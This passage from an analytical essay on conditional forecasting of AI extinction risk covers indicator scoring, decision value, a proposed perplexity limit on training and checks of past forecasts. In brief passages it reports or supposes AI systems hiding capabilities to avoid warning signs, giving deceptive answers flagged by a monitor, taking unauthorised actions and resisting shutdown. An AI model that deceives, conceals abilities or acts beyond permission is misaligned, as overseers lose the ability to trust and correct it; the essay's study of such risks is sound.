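Overlap can also differ between people, as it did for Arjun and Bernice in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*. It is therefore safer to calculate the added information for each person and then average the results.

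### Dates, routes and direction

The greedy method ignores when each indicator resolves. An indicator that resolves in 2030 may give weak evidence of something that a 2050 indicator will show clearly. If we score them together, the earlier one looks redundant and is dropped, even though it would have been the only evidence available for twenty years. We can avoid this by first choosing the set that would be most informative by 2030, then finding which later indicators would add the most to it.

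Extinction could also happen in several ways, such as through an engineered virus or AI systems seizing power. Re-scoring tends to spread a set across these routes, because once the forecaster has a good indicator of one route, further indicators of it add less. Without joint forecasts, a forecaster can use easier substitutes, such as reserving a place for each route or dropping any question that closely resembles a higher-ranked one, as McCaslin and colleagues did in their first screening. Resemblance is only a rough guide to overlap, though, since two questions on different subjects may depend on the same development.

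It also helps to include at least one sign of falling risk. If none of the warning signs occurs, researchers may have solved the problem, or the dangerous systems may be arriving later than expected. An accepted solution to alignment would help distinguish these two cases. A set chosen by sceptics' POM alone will probably lack such a sign.

### The sixteen-scenario survey

McCaslin and colleagues collected joint forecasts for one small set of four indicators:

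- CX30, AI systems shutting many people out of parts of ordinary life by 2030
- CQ30, a panel finding extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap by 2030
- CX50, AI killing more than a million people by 2050, with a weak response
- ZA50, a developer trying to shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050

The team planned to take the indicator with the highest mean POM and the one with the highest z-score from each of two periods, up to 2030 and after 2030. That rule would have selected VL70, about heavy spending on AI and little attention to safety, but they replaced it with ZA50, which had a higher POM and won more of its simulated comparisons. The four chosen indicators cover several kinds of harm, but all are warnings. Because the team chose them by individual score, the survey could show overlap among the four but not whether another set would have been better.

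Four indicators make sixteen scenarios, from all four happening to none. The team asked only the eight superforecasters to forecast every scenario, because the task was so laborious, and seven responded between February and May 2024. Each received a spreadsheet with their earlier answers and entered the probability of each scenario and their forecast of U if that scenario occurred. The sixteen probabilities had to add up to 100%. The team also showed each person the overall forecast of U that their answers implied.

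The published summary tree branches on two indicators, the pathogens and the million deaths, and averages over the other two. The superforecasters gave a 2.82% chance that both would happen. If both did, the average forecast would rise from 0.94% to 6.21%, or 6.6 times the baseline. If neither did, it would fall by about half. In the full tree, the forecast is about 10% (10.7 times the baseline) if all four indicators occur and about 0.3% (0.3 times the baseline) if none does.

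The branch with both pathogens and mass deaths is the most alarming in the summary tree, but it contains less than a fifth of the total risk (2.82% × 6.6 is about 19%). If both occurred, learning that the lockout and the power-seeking AI had occurred too would raise the forecast from 6.21% to about 10%. That is a modest rise for two more serious warnings, so the four may overlap, though we can't tell how much from an average of seven people's answers.

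### Why the baseline rose

The same group's average forecast in the main survey, in July 2023, was 0.25%. Two of the seven had since raised their forecasts, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in the intervening months, or the exercise of thinking through the scenarios, may have changed their minds. The other five hadn't changed theirs. The person at 4.2% accounted for about three quarters or more of the group's new average, so the tree mostly reflects that person's level of concern.

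Those two changes explain only part of the rise, since by themselves they would bring the average to about 0.8% at most. The rest probably comes from how the team combined the answers. It averaged the probabilities of each scenario across people, separately averaged the forecasts of U, and then multiplied the two averages. Suppose one person gives a scenario a 40% chance and a forecast of 0.1%, while another gives it a 0.5% chance and a forecast of 10%. For each of them, the scenario contributes about 0.05% or less to the risk of extinction. Multiplying their averages gives about 1%, over twenty times as much. Multiplying the group's average ratings for CX30 causes the same error.

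### What it means if nothing happens

Any one warning sign may be too unlikely for its absence to mean much, but in the tree's most reassuring scenario, none of the four occurs and the forecast falls by about 70%. For comparison, the worried experts in the main survey would have lowered their forecasts by about 40% based on the absence of ZA50 alone.

The figure of 0.3 also implies that at least 70% of extinctions would follow one or more of the four indicators. Sensitivity is likelihood times relative risk, so no more than 30% of extinctions could occur without any of the indicators, however likely their absence is. The forecasters may believe the 70% figure, but it is a strong claim about four events chosen from a list of 75, two of which must happen by 2030 to count.

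Full reassurance would also come late, because only CX30 and CQ30 can resolve no by the end of 2030. Forecasters must wait until 2050 for the other two.

Some people would find the lack of warnings much less comforting. Will Aldred, who questioned the experts' forecasts about warning shots, also pointed to the argument that the most dangerous AI systems will probably be good at avoiding them. If so, a quiet period could mean that AI is safe or that it is hiding what it can do. There is no comparable figure for the worried experts, the camp most likely to hold this view, because they did not take the sixteen-scenario survey. The paired questions that McCaslin and colleagues posted on Metaculus don't provide one either, because none of them covers the case where all four indicators fail to occur.

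## Whether an informative indicator can change a decision

If none of the four warnings in the sixteen-scenario survey occurred, the superforecasters' forecast of extinction would fall by about 70%. A government that accepted the new figure might still spend what it had planned on AI safety. McCaslin and colleagues argue that an indicator's relevance to policy is proportional to the strength of its link with the outcome and the likelihood of observing it, but neither quantity depends on what actions a government can take or what they would cost.

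Decision theory has an older definition of the value of information, which the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard set out in *Information Value Theory* in 1966. It compares the expected result of making the best choice now with the expected result of getting some information first and then choosing. The difference is the most the information is worth. If the best choice would be the same whatever the information turned out to be, the information is worth nothing.

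In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or the lowest rival bid. Its costs could be anything from 0 to 1 (in millions of dollars, say) and the rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with every value in each range equally likely. The company's best bid is 1.25, which gives an average profit of about 0.28. Learning its costs before bidding would add only 0.01 to that average, but learning the rival's bid would double it.

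Howard contrasted this approach with Claude Shannon's theory of information, which measures uncertainty from probabilities alone. POM follows Shannon in using only probabilities, so a forecaster can calculate it without knowing whether anyone has a decision to make.

### A policy worth adopting above 5%

Suppose a government is considering a strict licensing scheme that would halve the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100. The scheme is expensive, so the government would adopt it only if it removed at least 2.5 percentage points of risk. Halving the risk removes that much only if P(U) is at least 5%, and the government's current forecast is 1%.

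One available indicator has a 20% chance of occurring and a relative risk of 3. Its POM is 6.9%, higher than the superforecasters' average for any indicator in *Conditional Trees*. But the forecast would rise to 3% if the indicator occurred and fall to 0.5% if it didn't, and the government would reject the scheme either way, so the indicator has no value for this decision.

Another indicator has a 0.5% chance of occurring, a relative risk of 8 and a POM of only 0.9%. If it occurred, the forecast would rise to 8%, and the scheme would remove 4 points of risk at a cost equivalent to 2.5, a net gain of 1.5 points. With a 0.5% chance of that gain, the indicator is worth 0.0075 points in advance. This is only about 1.6% of what the government would gain from knowing in advance whether extinction would happen without the scheme, but it is more than the value of the other indicator, which anyone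 choosing by POM would have picked.

The same calculation works for any threshold. If t is the threshold, b is the share of the risk that the policy removes, and P is the forecast after the answer, then

Decision value = b × [average of max(0, P − t) − max(0, P(U) − t)]

The average covers both answers, weighted by their probabilities. The table applies this to policies that would all halve the risk but have different costs, and therefore different thresholds. The values are in percentage points of extinction risk, after subtracting the policy's cost.

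| Adopt the policy above | Indicator with 20% chance, relative risk 3 | Indicator with 0.5% chance, relative risk 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 0.08 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.0175 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.0075 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.7%, the government would adopt the policy without further information. The 20% indicator is still useful because its absence would lower the forecast to 0.5%, and the government could then save the expense of the policy. At a threshold of 10%, neither indicator could lead it to act. The ranking of the two indicators reverses at a threshold of about 2.9%, so no single score could rank them correctly for both a government that acts at 2% and one that acts at 5%. This is a more serious problem for the proportionality claim than the choice of formula, because any measure made only from P(U), P(c) and P(U|c) has it.

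The indicator's value may not stay at zero, though. If the 20% indicator occurred and later news doubled the forecast again, the forecast would reach 6% and the government would adopt the licensing scheme. Governments also have other options, such as requiring developers to report incidents. That rule costs much less than licensing and might be worth having at 2%, in which case the decision to introduce it could depend on the 20% indicator. We need to know the decision-maker's other options before we dismiss an indicator as irrelevant.

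### Scoring for users nobody has met

Defenders of POM can reasonably reply that McCaslin and colleagues were writing for policymakers in general and could not know each one's threshold. When the users are unknown, it makes sense to average an indicator's decision value over many possible thresholds, as a logarithmic score does.

The mathematics comes from work on scoring rules by the statistician Mark Schervish, published in 1989. Take the decision value at each threshold, leaving out b, and multiply it by a weight that depends on the threshold. For VOI in natural logarithms, the sum over all thresholds is

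VOI = ∫ value(t) × 1 ÷ [t × (1 − t)] dt

This weight spreads the thresholds evenly on a log-odds scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts for about as much as the range from 1% to 10%. Squared change spreads them evenly between 0 and 100%, so thresholds below 1% get only a hundredth of the total weight. Someone choosing indicators for unknown officials who worry about small risks would probably prefer the logarithmic version.

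A high POM means that an indicator would be useful to a broad range of hypothetical users. The 20% indicator scores almost eight times as high as the 0.5% one because it is much more valuable at low thresholds, and the average includes many low thresholds. The average is also calculated as if every user's policy would remove the same share of the risk, and it includes users with thresholds that few real governments have.

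Averaging over a plausible range of thresholds partly solves this problem. If we include only thresholds between 2% and 10%, the 20% indicator still has the higher value, but by less than a factor of two. If we include only those above 3%, it has no value. POM is therefore a reasonable way to shorten a list of 75 questions before anyone knows who will use the list, but there is no reason to keep using the average once a particular ministry asks for help with a particular policy.

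Even then, some useful information would score zero, because it changes the estimate of how well a policy works but not the forecast of the risk. Suppose a government puts the risk of extinction at 4% and is considering a safeguard that costs the equivalent of 1.5 percentage points of risk. The safeguard has an even chance of halving the risk and otherwise does nothing. On average it would remove 1 point, so the government shouldn't buy it. If a trial found that it worked, it would remove 2 points and be worth buying. But a forecaster asked for the risk *without* the safeguard would say 4% both before and after the trial, so the trial has a POM of zero even though it could change the decision.

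### Predictors and levers

Even an indicator that would make a government act may be a poor guide to what it should do. In the institute's project on disagreement, the worried participants would have cut their forecast sharply if three of five named alignment researchers became less worried. A government could pay those researchers to publish lower risk estimates, which would make the indicator resolve yes without making AI any less dangerous.

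The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes P(U|c), the probability of U after *observing* c, from P(U|do(c)), its probability after someone *makes* c happen. The two can differ when c is a symptom of U or shares a cause with it. McCaslin and colleagues collected only the first kind of probability, which is enough for forecasting. Evaluating a policy usually requires the second kind, because a policy usually makes something happen.

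The same mistake can take less obvious forms than bribing the researchers. Suppose a regulator made ZA50 a target and fined any developer that had to shut down a power-seeking AI system. Developers might then leave such systems running, which would make the warning sign rarer while increasing the danger.

Medicine has a long record of this kind of failure. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that doctors use in place of the outcome they care about, often because the outcome takes years to observe. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them, believing they would save lives.

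The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that belief with two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. The researchers first confirmed that one of the drugs reduced each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned 1,498 patients to continue with it or take a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Of these deaths, 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo were attributed to arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

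The extra heartbeats did predict death, and a forecaster could have used them to estimate a patient's chances accurately. But it was a mistake to infer from this that suppressing them would help.

Some surrogates work. Regulators approve drugs for lowering blood pressure because many trials, with several types of drug, have found that lowering it prevents strokes. But researchers established that link by counting strokes, and the heart trial exposed the error only because enough patients died for researchers to compare the groups. Nobody can run either kind of study on extinction, so a claim that acting on an indicator would lower the risk has to rest on an argument about mechanisms.

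### Warnings that provoke a response

Will Aldred's question about warning shots raises a further problem for policy. A warning shot can raise the estimated risk because it is bad news and lower it because people react, and these two effects can cancel out completely in a single conditional forecast.

In an invented example, a forecaster puts U at 1% and gives a 10% chance to an AI disaster that kills a million people. If the disaster happens, there is an 80% chance that governments respond well and U falls to 0.25%, and a 20% chance that they respond badly and U rises to 4%. The average after the disaster is 0.8 × 0.25% + 0.2 × 4% = 1%, so the disaster has a relative risk of 1 and a POM of zero, even though people would regard it as one of the most important events of the century.

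CX50, the question about AI systems killing more than a million people, also requires an ineffective response, which excludes cases in which the disaster leads to safety. In the invented example, a disaster followed by a bad response has a 2% chance, a relative risk of 4 and a POM of about 1%. The extra condition may partly explain why CX50 got the highest average score from superforecasters, though that average depended heavily on one person.

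The condition makes CX50 a better predictor but less useful to the people who would have to respond. An official deciding what to do in the week after the deaths needs to compare the risk under a strong response with the risk under a weak one. By the time CX50 resolves yes, the response has failed. A yes could still justify a second attempt or lead someone outside government to prepare for the worst, but the most important decision would already have been made.

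An effective planned response to an indicator can also make the indicator look uninformative, because forecasters take the response into account. The rare indicator described earlier would raise the forecast from 1% to 8%. Suppose the government announces that it will adopt the licensing scheme if the event happens. The scheme halves the risk, so a forecaster who believes the announcement should give a conditional forecast of 4%. If the scheme removed seven eighths of the risk, the conditional forecast would be 1%, almost the same as if the event had never happened.

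A survey can avoid this by asking for two conditional forecasts, one assuming the policy follows the event and one assuming it doesn't. The difference between them estimates what the policy would achieve, which the official can compare with its cost.

### Forecasts that include the policy

McCaslin and colleagues plan to address policy decisions at a later stage of their work. In the full forecasting project they describe, researchers first choose questions and collect forecasts, then ask experts and skilled forecasters which policies would most reduce the risk and what those policies would cost. Finally, they show policymakers the results and ask what would make the results more relevant. *Conditional Trees* covers the first part of this cycle, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that many projects will not include every stage.

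The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. The indicator was whether an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. If a model did so, the median forecast rose to 1.5% a year, a relative risk of 5.

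The institute also asked what would happen if governments then required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and developers protected their models against misuse. With both measures in place, the median forecast fell to 0.4%. An official can now compare the risk after the warning with and without these measures, two numbers that were missing from the AI extinction studies.

How much the test result matters depends on how large a reduction in risk would justify the safeguards. Before a model passes the test, the annual risk is only 0.3%, so the safeguards can remove at most 0.3 percentage points. Afterwards they remove 1.1 points. A government that would need a reduction of at least half a point to justify the safeguards should wait for the result before introducing them. If a tenth of a point would be enough, it might reasonably introduce them at once, and the test would matter much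 less. Reducing the annual chance of at least 100,000 deaths by 1.1 points prevents at least 1,100 deaths a year on average, which a finance ministry can weigh against a budget.

The estimates are still opinions, and the difference between two group medians may not match the effect that any individual expert had in mind. Passing the test is also mainly a sign of broader AI progress. A world in which AI can match leading virologists probably has AI that is more capable in other ways too, so preventing models from passing this one test would not necessarily return the risk to 0.3%. Asking directly about safeguards avoids that inference.

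The institute's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024) also connected forecasts with policies. It surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters about the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. The participants also judged how much various policies, including a secure crisis communications network for nuclear-armed states, would change the risk.

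The gap between the two groups matters for only some of these decisions. If a communications network is cheap enough to be worthwhile at a risk of 0.5%, a government can build it without finding out which group is right. If a much more expensive policy is worthwhile only above 3%, the choice depends on which group the government believes, and an indicator that brought their forecasts together would be valuable. A measure of disagreement such as VOD can't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't account for the risk at which a policy becomes worthwhile.

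Neither study is about extinction, and their outcomes are far less severe. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would kill about one person in 80,000, and a nuclear war that killed 10 million would kill about one in 800. The estimated effects of the policies may not hold for larger disasters. Screening DNA orders could stop a small group from buying the parts of a dangerous virus, but it might do little against a state laboratory, or an AI system, with its own equipment for making DNA. The studies are good evidence that forecasters can answer questions about an indicator and a policy together, but they don't show which policies would prevent extinction.

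### When a measure becomes a limit

The most direct way to connect an indicator to a decision is to agree beforehand what will happen when the indicator reaches a certain level. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed such a rule for AI development.

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text. *Pretraining loss* is the average penalty for its predictions on a logarithmic scoring rule, and *perplexity* expresses the same quantity in another way. Lower is better for both. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's own measurements as a first step.

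A forum post from the same day, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), quotes the central passage. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, and expects the main current methods of auditing models to get worse. Under the proposal, developers would therefore agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, made the broader case for limits on 30 November.

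Crossing such a limit would be a very poor indicator by the standards of *Conditional Trees*. Suppose a forecaster puts U at 1% and is 95% sure that some developer will cross the limit by 2030. Even if extinction is impossible without crossing it, the relative risk can't exceed 1.05 and the POM can't exceed about 0.9%. But crossing the limit may still matter a great deal to policy, because it determines when the safety check is due, and the forecaster may have little idea when that will be. Car owners have their brakes inspected after a fixed number of miles for the same reason, although they know from the start that the car will get there.

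But a trigger has to track the danger closely enough to go off at the right time. Anthropic's chief science officer doubts that perplexity does (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models improve through feedback on tasks such as solving scientific problems and writing code. Kaplan still welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool.

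In Kaplan's figures, reported in the Chinese news article *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), the OpenAI models GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at roughly the same loss, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

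Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that assigned zero probability to the letter Z could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but subtler ones would be harder to catch, and it might be unclear whether a change in the training objective was a trick at all.

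Even honest developers could get misleading results. Language models divide text into pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would appear closer to a limit on perplexity per token. This problem seems the easiest to fix. Measuring loss per character would remove the difference in units, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of texts for testing every developer's models.

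The third objection resembles what happened in the heart trial. A limit on pretraining would give a company a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. The limit could therefore keep the measurement low while making the models more dangerous, without anyone trying to cheat.

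Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies could keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then use them all at once when it was lifted or when someone broke it. Thieves could also steal the unused methods. They still support the proposal, because they think a temporary limit does harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained, and that developers could amend a flawed standard once they had one. They would prefer a version that also restricted the build-up of unused methods.

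Kaplan would add other measurements, including the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A developer would find it harder to game several measures at once. The last two are closer to what people fear, but they are also harder to measure. METR's work with Anthropic showed that even evaluators with private data can struggle to say whether a model has crossed a threshold for automated research. Perplexity is attractive partly because anyone with the model and the test texts can calculate it.

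Altman and Brockman's proposal includes a response, which most extinction indicators lack. Developers would stop at the limit until they could monitor their models well enough to continue. But Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their post gives no figure for the first limit, names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty for a company that ignores it.

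## Checking the indicators as events come in

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction by 2100 in time to be useful, but researchers can check three parts of an indicator forecast much sooner. They can check whether indicators occur about as often as people predicted and whether, when an indicator resolves, people change their forecast of U by as much as they said they would. They can also test conditional forecasts on subjects where the final outcome is known within days or months, to learn whether people make them well.

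Only the first of these checks has had a substantial test, and that test used ordinary forecasting questions, not ones chosen for their link to extinction. A study of biological risk comes close to testing the second. For the third, the Forecasting Research Institute has tried conditional trees on baseball games, but McCaslin and colleagues mention the experiment without giving results.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

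By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the participants' forecasts and compared them with those of educated members of the public.

AI progressed faster than most participants expected. The table uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probability each group assigned to four results before they occurred.

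| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four of these events depended on language models improving quickly, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. They would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1 only if they were independent. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. For example, the median expert expected machines to be capturing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the median superforecaster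 expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Participants did much better than the public, but individually they didn't beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than their individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the algorithm that extended the trend. Anyone estimating P(c) for an indicator should therefore use a group's median and also write down the forecast they would get by extending the current trend.

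An earlier experiment showed the same weakness in forecasts about AI. From 2021 to 2023, machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters recruited through the company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

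### What an error in P(c) does to a score

Suppose the median sceptic in the institute's project on disagreement, where U was existential catastrophe, made a similar mistake about the chance that METR would find dangerous autonomous abilities. If they raise that chance from 1% to 5%, they must also change at least one of their other forecasts. The new score depends on which forecasts they keep.

| What the sceptic keeps | P(c) | U now | U if it occurs | U if it doesn't | POM |
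|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.091% | 1.8% |
| U now, and U if it occurs | 5% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.053% | 10.5% |
| Both conditional forecasts | 5% | 0.136% | 1% | 0.091% | 6.3% |
| U now, and the sensitivity | 5% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.095% | 0.3% |

In the second row, the sceptic now believes that half of all catastrophes would follow such a finding, whereas the original forecasts implied a tenth. In the third, they now think the world is somewhat more dangerous than they did before. In the last, they still think the finding would precede a tenth of catastrophes, but they now expect it in many more of the safe worlds too, so its relative risk falls from 10 to 2.

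The last row may well be the most realistic when an AI ability turns out to be easier to reach than people thought, because someone who considered it very difficult probably also assumed that any system with that ability would be formidable in other ways. So the same correction to P(c) can multiply an indicator's score by nearly six or divide it by seven, and the only way to tell which is to ask the forecaster for all the numbers again.

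### A warning sign that came early

One indicator in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risk was an AI model matching the top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected this after 2030. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey and more than five years earlier than the median respondent expected. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* puts o3's score at 43.8%, compared with an average of 22.1% for expert virologists with internet access on questions in their own specialities.

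This early result also allows a rough check of the conditional forecast. The median expert had expected such a result to raise the risk of a major human-caused epidemic in 2028 from 0.3% to 1.5%. Some months after o3 achieved it, the institute asked another group to forecast nearly the same outcome, and their median forecast for 2028 was 0.3%.

That is only weak evidence that the fivefold increase never happened, because the comparison is loose. The second group included different kinds of experts and a larger share of superforecasters, and its members may have assumed that developers would add safeguards. Some may not have heard about o3's score. Still, a conditional forecast could plausibly be too high in a case like this, because experts who expected the ability after 2030 had to imagine a world in which it arrived by early 2026, and they may have imagined AI advancing just as fast in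 every other respect.

### Whether people revise as they said they would

The second group took part in the closest thing yet to a direct test of whether forecasters revise their estimates as they said they would. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a randomised trial run by the nonprofit Active Site. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks like those needed to reconstruct a virus. Some could use only the internet, and the others could also use language models. Before learning the results, the forecasters recorded how various outcomes would change their estimates of biological risk.

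The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with language models to complete all three core tasks, and 12% of those without. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

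A fall makes sense, since language models had helped less than people expected. But the published results are only for the group as a whole, so they don't show whether each forecaster changed their forecast by the amount they had announced. The forecasters had also seen one another's answers by the second survey, which could explain part of the change.

No one has tested whether the forecasters would raise their forecasts after bad news, as they said they would. They also considered a future repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without them, the median outbreak forecast would rise to 0.7%. If a repeat produces a similar result, Parry and colleagues could ask the same people for new forecasts and check whether they have more than doubled.

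The trial also gives a reason not to correct AI forecasts in only one direction. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores, but in the trial they overestimated how much AI would help people do difficult laboratory work. Superforecasters, who had been furthest off on the benchmarks, came closest on the trial, and virologists did worst. Several of the 2030 indicators depend on how people and institutions use AI, so raising every P(c) just because models have improved quickly would be a mistake.

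### Where the 2030 indicators stand

Both groups in *Conditional Trees* rated the same six interview questions due by 2030. The superforecasters' average probabilities add up to 1.9 and the experts' to 2.4, so each group expected about two of the six events to occur. The number that occur will reveal little about which group forecast better, but the groups disagreed a good deal about which ones would occur.

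| Indicator | Superforecasters' P(c) | Experts' P(c) | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL30: deep-learning revenue | 33% | 17% | Cannot resolve yes until figures for 2030 appear |
| ZD30: deceptive AI | 32% | 66% | Probably met, by its weakest criterion |
| EX30: autonomous purchasing | 35% | 54% | Open; turns on what counts as autonomous |
| CX30: administrative disempowerment | 16% | 37% | Open; one criterion is arguable |

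VL30 requires revenue to double in each two-year period, which means average growth of about 41% a year. The first period ended in 2025, so reports from the four market research firms VL30 relies on could already rule out a yes, but only if none of the four shows a doubling. A single period without a doubling disqualifies a firm's series, however fast revenue grows afterwards. A firm might also change its definition of deep learning, which could create or remove a doubling.

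The third of ZD30's three alternatives, a developer's own report of deceptive behaviour, is the easiest to meet. OpenAI published roughly that in September 2024, a month after the study came out. In its safety report on the o1-preview model, OpenAI said that an automated monitor had flagged about 0.8% of the model's answers as deceptive. In some of these, the model's written reasoning contained signs that the answer was made up. The criterion doesn't exclude false answers given in a test, though a strict judge might object that they are not what the expert had in mind.

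Anthropic's security incidents of 2026 were more alarming but fit ZD30 less well, because the models gained access to real systems through a configuration mistake, not deception. ZD30's first alternative requires an official analysis finding that the system deceived, or may have deceived, its developers or deployers. The second requires at least $10,000 of damage and a panel's finding that the system concealed its plans or deceived people about them.

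If ZD30 has occurred, that favours the experts by about two to one, because they gave it twice the probability that the superforecasters did. It should also have raised the superforecasters' forecasts of extinction, since their average relative risk for it was 3.2. But it is hard to believe that a statistic about 0.8% of test answers tripled anyone's forecast. The superforecasters were probably imagining a more serious event when they gave that figure.

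EX30 also has three alternatives. One is an executive's statement about one company. Another is a survey of chief executives finding that AI handles an average of 10% of purchasing at S&P 500 companies without direct human involvement. The third, probably the easiest to meet, requires products designed to make "complex, novel purchasing decisions" autonomously to have either $10 billion in revenue or a million users. Shopping tools can reach a million users quickly, but many shouldn't count because they leave the decision to the customer. For instance, when OpenAI began letting Americans buy goods inside ChatGPT in September 2025, users still had to confirm each purchase.

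A false positive for CX30 from age checks on social networks is now a real possibility. Since December 2025, Australian law has required large social media platforms to prevent children under 16 from holding accounts. The government announced in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, equivalent to roughly 17% of the population and above CX30's threshold of 10%. But one child can have several accounts, and platforms relied partly on the ages users had given, so these figures don't establish that AI restricted enough people to meet the threshold. CX30's exclusion for illegal parts of the internet may also apply.

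The published evidence suggests that METR has not made the finding that the project on disagreement used as an indicator, which is that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and resist being shut down. In their October review, METR's reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because Anthropic's models had limited abilities, and they would probably not have given that reason if the models could do all three. The UK AI Security Institute's report of unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 doesn't meet the criteria either, since acting without permission on the internet is only a small part of what they require.

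Forecasting platforms have added little so far. Manifold's market for ZA50 has attracted very few traders. The Metaculus series that McCaslin and colleagues opened in August 2024 may become more useful, because it includes pairs of conditional questions and stays open until July 2100. When an indicator in a pair resolves, Metaculus cancels the question conditional on the outcome that didn't occur. Researchers can then compare the last forecast on the remaining question with what people say about U afterwards.

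The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same experts repeatedly about AI progress and its effects. The institute hopes to use the panel to identify the most accurate AI forecasters. Adding the 2030 indicators to the surveys would show how the experts' estimates of P(c) change as the deadline approaches. Also asking for conditional forecasts would show whether their views on how the indicators relate to extinction have changed.

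Forecasts should change a little even while an indicator question is still open. Suppose a forecaster puts U at 1% and gives an indicator event a 20% chance and a relative risk of 3. Suppose also that the event is equally likely to happen in either half of the period. If the first half passes without it, its chance falls to about 11%, and the forecast of U should fall to about 0.78%. A forecaster still at 1% has either seen bad news elsewhere or failed to update. The fall should be smaller if the event is much more likely to happen late in the period, as many AI events may be.

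### Evidence on long-range and conditional forecasts

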